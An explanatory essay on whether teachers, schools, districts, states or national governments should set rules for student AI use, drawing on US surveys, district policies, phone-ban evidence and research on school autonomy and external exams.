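A teacher knows what each assignment is for. She can forbid chatbots in the week her class learns to factorise quadratics and allow them a month later, when factorising is only one step in a longer problem. A district office can't time a rule that closely. Timing matters because the experiments suggest that AI's effect depends on the task and on how students use it.

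The drawback of letting teachers decide is that students have to keep track of several sets of rules. More than half of teens in a survey by the USC Center for Applied Research in Education said that different teachers have different rules. A student might outline an essay with ChatGPT in history, where the teacher encourages it, and face a cheating charge for doing the same in English. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes that only 44% of teens in Common Sense Media's survey had received guidance on when they should and should not use AI for coursework.

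In the RAND survey behind Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), *More Students Use AI for Homework*, only about one in three middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive. Rules seem more common in the USC survey, where a third of teens reported a ban and another half reported rules on when they could use AI, but some of those teens may have been thinking of one teacher's rules.

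Teachers often decide without much help. The table combines figures from Langreo's *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (2026), Rubin's *Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*, GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) and Constantin's *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (2026).

| Source of the figures | What teachers said | Share |
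|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Walton Family Foundation, early 2026 | No formal guidance on using AI in their work | 82% |
| Same survey | No guidance at all, even informal | 34% |
| Educators for Excellence, 2026 | No training in supporting students' use of AI | 43% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024–25 | Some training or information from their school | About half |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Their school's AI policy is clear | 6% |

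Gallup asked about teachers' own work, such as grading and tutoring, so a teacher with no formal guidance on that work may still know how her students are allowed to use AI. The training figure matters more here, because a teacher with no training in how students use chatbots is poorly placed to judge which assignments can safely allow chatbots.

AI use has spread ahead of training. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey that included 806 teachers of Grades 6 to 12, 85% of the teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. MeriTalk SLG reports that 46% said their school generally permitted AI, up from 36% a year earlier.

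Ray Yanek, a high school English teacher in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that some teachers don't experiment with AI because they don't know what is acceptable. If these teachers get no guidance, their students may get no AI lessons, even though nobody decided to leave AI out.

### One rule for the whole school

A school can do things a teacher can't do alone, such as collecting phones at the door, finding rooms for supervised tests and handling every accusation of cheating the same way. It can also tell parents what the rules are, which few schools seem to do well. In the USC survey, 52% of the parents of teens were unsure of the rules at their children's schools.

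Phone policies provide the best evidence on whether a schoolwide rule works better than separate rules for each classroom. In a national survey of more than 20,000 educators, strict schoolwide phone policies were associated with less phone use in class, K-12 Dive reports. Angela Duckworth, the psychologist who leads the research, told Knowledge at Wharton that teachers were happier under stricter policies.

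These findings are preliminary, and schools that were already orderly may find a strict rule easier to adopt. The survey also compares strict rules with loose ones rather than school rules with teachers' rules, and a uniform school rule can be lenient. Still, other evidence is consistent with these findings. In the survey by Silver and colleagues, enforcement slipped less over the year in schools with all-day bans than in schools with looser rules.

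In an Education Week survey (2026), a California high school teacher said their school banned phones in class but let each teacher make exceptions. Some teachers didn't enforce the ban, so those who did had to fight over phones that others ignored. In the same survey, 41% of teachers said their school's phone rules were not consistently enforced, but only 20% of school leaders agreed. School leaders may likewise overestimate how consistently teachers apply an AI rule.

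The evidence on phones gives more support to school rules as a way to reduce phone use than as a way to raise test scores, which barely moved even in schools with locked pouches. This evidence applies only partly to AI. A phone distracts students in much the same way in maths and in history, so one rule suits both lessons, but a worksheet on fractions and a research project may need different rules for AI.

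A school could therefore standardise the labels and let teachers choose which one to use. Each assignment might carry one of three: no AI, AI for feedback only, or AI allowed. "Feedback only" would then mean the same thing in every classroom. In August 2025, the school board in Miami-Dade, Florida, asked for a similar tiered framework that teachers could apply to tasks and assignments. A year later, Mills Rodrigo found no sign that the district had published one, though it had given its high school students Google's Gemini in the meantime.

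Labels don't make homework rules easier to enforce. Principals can't monitor students at home any better than teachers can, and the USC survey found as much AI use in schools with bans as in schools without them.

### What districts and states control

Districts buy the software, sign the contracts, manage student accounts and run the web filter. A single teacher lacks the time and legal knowledge to check what a company does with children's data, and the bargaining power to change it.

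Checking whether a product helps students learn is harder. K-12 Dive reports that Stanford's SCALE Initiative reviewed more than 1,100 research papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that evaluated its effect on students or teachers. Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault (2026), in *Leading Through Uncertainty*, write that software companies have more staff and marketing than the state education agencies trying to assess what they say. They warn that districts with little money may have to rely on sellers' claims or on restrictive policies that avoid AI altogether.

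States can do some of this work once for everyone. Utah negotiates statewide contracts for AI tools and does part of the privacy checking centrally. Louisiana supported pilots of several products and required independent research on them. Harrison and colleagues report positive early results from these pilots, but they did not evaluate the tools themselves. One of the products was Amira, the reading tutor whose AI New York City is switching off. Children's reading scores in the two places could eventually show which decision was right.

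A district's ban on student use can also miss the most serious privacy risks. Britten reports that, in most of the districts her organisation was working with, staff misuse had posed greater risks than student misuse. Some staff had put special education records into chatbots without removing identifying details. Yet 65% of the policies in her sample were written mainly for students.

### The American patchwork in 2026

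Education Week reported in October 2025 that only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to have comprehensive AI policies. By May 2026, Langreo counted at least seven states with laws requiring districts to have policies on AI use. Ohio's 2025 law required the state education department to write a model policy. Every district and charter school had until 1 July 2026 to adopt it or write its own consistent policy.

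A law like Ohio's ensures that a policy exists, but neighbouring districts can adopt very different rules and still comply. The table shows how much rules varied in other states as the 2026–27 school year began, according to Mills Rodrigo.

| District | Rule for students |
|---|---|
| Chicago, Illinois | May use approved tools as a "co-pilot"; the approved list leaves out ChatGPT |
| Houston, Texas | Under 14, pre-approved tools in class with staff supervising; older students need permission from parents and teachers |
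| Katy, Texas | No generative AI up to Grade 6 |
| Haddonfield, New Jersey | No generative AI up to Grade 2 |
| Orange County, Florida | May use AI for research but not to produce graded work; teachers set classroom rules |

An 11-year-old in Houston can use a pre-approved AI tool in a lesson, but one in Katy, just west of the city, can't. Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* lists bans by individual districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota and Washington as well as Texas. Chicago's rules may not last, because by the end of August half of the candidates for the city's school board had promised to support tighter limits, including a three-year moratorium.

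State averages can mislead. On Britten's scale, where 5 means prohibition, Texas averages 5.0, so every Texan district or school in her sample bans AI. But Houston, the largest district in the state, gives students an education version of ChatGPT. Her Texan sample must have left out Houston and is probably small.

Binding rules seem to influence districts more than advice does. In Britten's sample, 63% of the districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% of all the policies mentioned it. Districts could follow the guidance without citing it, so it may have had more influence than that figure suggests. Many state agencies can only advise, because districts guard their independence. Of the 28 states and territories that answered Harrison and colleagues' question about binding rules, seven had issued them or planned to. The 28 were probably more active on AI than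 most.

When it is unclear who decides, each level can also end up waiting for the one above. At Yanek's school, the teachers want direction from the school's leaders, who are waiting for the Illinois state board and perhaps the federal government. Louisiana published guidance in 2024, and Justin Wax, a principal there, told Langreo that clear limits let teachers decide whether they want to use a tool without first having to ask whether they may.

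### What only a government can settle

Governments can change national exams and set age limits that apply everywhere. A history teacher in England who distrusts coursework can't stop it counting towards an A level, but Ofqual can propose that change for every school. If one school could make the change alone, its students might get lower marks than equally good students elsewhere, so few schools would want to go first.

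National rules can also leave large gaps. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act covers software that grades pupils but not software that does their homework. The United States has no federal guidelines on AI in schools, although a 2025 executive order supports training in AI skills. American high school students take no national exam like the A level, so no federal body could do what Ofqual can.

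A mistake in national policy affects every child at once and can take years to correct. England's first new GCSEs, for example, won't reach classrooms until 2029, and chatbots will have changed again by then. A uniform national rule also leaves researchers without a comparison group within the country, unless the government introduces the rule in stages or some places follow it more closely than others, as in Norway.

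### School autonomy and external exams

Long before students used AI chatbots, the economist Ludger Woessmann and his colleagues studied how much schools should decide for themselves. They looked at school autonomy (the freedom to choose things like courses, staff and spending) and at external exams, which are exams set by an outside body, such as GCSEs.

Letting schools decide could help because a school knows its students better than a ministry does. But a school may also use that freedom to make its staff's work easier or its results look better. An external exam discourages this by showing outsiders what the students can do.

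Woessmann (2005), in *The Effect Heterogeneity of Central Examinations*, used student data from three international tests and found that schools make better use of their autonomy where an external exam checks the results. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of exams from other differences between countries with and without them.

Hanushek, Link and Woessmann (2013), in *Does School Autonomy Make Sense Everywhere?*, used a stronger method. They combined four rounds of PISA from 2000 to 2009, covering more than a million students in 42 countries. They calculated the share of schools with autonomy in each country from principals' reports of which decisions their schools could make. They used national shares because, within a country, good schools may be more likely to get autonomy. Comparing each country with itself over time kept lasting features such as culture from distorting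 the result.

More school autonomy went with higher scores in rich, high-performing countries and with lower scores in poorer, low-performing ones. One explanation is that the quality of local decisions depends on the people and institutions making them. If a school has few trained teachers and nobody checks its results, a national curriculum may serve its students better than the school's own choices. The method can't rule out the effects of other policies that countries changed in the same years, and the data end well before generative AI.

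### Applying the research to AI

Nobody in these studies used a chatbot, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. If the findings carry over, schools and teachers should decide how to use AI in lessons only where someone outside the school checks what students can do without AI and the people deciding know enough to decide well.

The first condition matters because AI makes it easier for a school to look good. Suppose one school lets students write coursework with chatbots and reports an average mark of 80, while a stricter school reports 70. If the first school then averages 55 on a supervised external exam and the stricter school averages 65, parents can see that the stricter school taught more. Without the exam, the first school seems better and the stricter one has a reason to copy it.

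The second condition is doubtful even in rich countries. American teachers are trained, but many have had no training in how students use AI. In this respect, American schools may be more like the schools that autonomy hurt than those it helped.

This inference leads to roughly the division of decisions shown below. In the United States, states would make most of the decisions that national governments make elsewhere.

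| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a final qualification comes from supervised work | National or state exam authority | Keeps marks comparable and shows what students can do alone |
| Which tools meet privacy rules | State or large district | Needs lawyers and bargaining power |
| Web filters and student accounts | District | Runs the network |
| Phones, AI labels and accusations of cheating | School | Needs the same treatment in every classroom |
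| Whether a lesson or assignment uses an approved tool | Teacher | Knows what the task is meant to teach |

In this system, a Grade 10 chemistry teacher could let her class use an approved AI tutor to prepare for an experiment, but she couldn't sign the class up for an app that nobody had checked. A lab report written at home would count for little in the final grade.

The main evidence against relying on exams comes from the Chinese county, where most AI users outsourced their homework despite high-stakes entrance exams. An external exam can reveal the harm, but often only after a student has lost a year or more of practice. Schools would still need short supervised tests during the year, which a central exam authority can't run for them.

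### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of uniform rules can use the same research. If local decisions do harm where local knowledge is weak, they can argue that teachers should not decide yet, because 43% have had no training in supporting students' use of AI. A simple ban is easier for teachers to carry out. It may prevent some good lessons, but those lessons depend on skills that many teachers haven't had a chance to learn.

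Uniform rules would also make students' treatment depend less on which school they attend. An opinion article in the Mississippi Free Press argues that a coherent state policy produces more consistent standards, while local policies depend on a school's resources. PACE, a California research centre, found that individual use of AI in the state's districts often outpaces coordinated policy and support.

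Families also differ in how they use AI. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens. Higher-income parents used AI more than lower-income parents and encouraged their teens to use it more. RAND warns that this could widen the income gap in teens' use of AI for schoolwork. In Pew's survey, however, poorer teens were the most likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots. Both findings could be true if richer teens more often use AI with a parent's guidance and poorer teens more often rely on it heavily, but neither study tested that.

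If the gap comes from what parents teach their children about AI at home, requiring every school to teach students how to use AI would narrow it more than a uniform ban, which wouldn't change what they learn there. Equity therefore supports a common rule, but not necessarily a ban.

Public opinion doesn't settle the choice either. Rubin reports that in a National Parents Union survey of 1,528 parents in September 2026, 71% supported a ban on student chatbot use throughout the school day, and 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively. A school could do both by teaching about AI without letting students open a chatbot, but parents may have agreed with both ideas because each sounded responsible.

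The case for uniform rules is strongest for young children. They are still learning to read and calculate, there is little evidence that they gain from chatbots, and a rule that covers a whole age group is easy to explain. A national or state government could set that limit, and ignoring local differences would do little harm. It would do more harm for 16-year-olds, because the same tool can help with one assignment and undermine another.

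As a compromise for older students, a state could limit them to a short list of approved AI tools until their school has trained its staff and runs regular supervised tests, then let its teachers choose more freely. This would meet both conditions from the autonomy research, but well-funded schools would probably qualify first, as Harrison and colleagues' account of district resources suggests. To avoid widening the gap, the state would have to pay for training in the poorest districts before the others.

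Different local rules also let researchers compare policies, which uniform rules don't, as long as someone records the results. Houston and Katy students take the same Texas state tests, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare scores in the grades where Katy bans AI with scores in the same grades in Houston.
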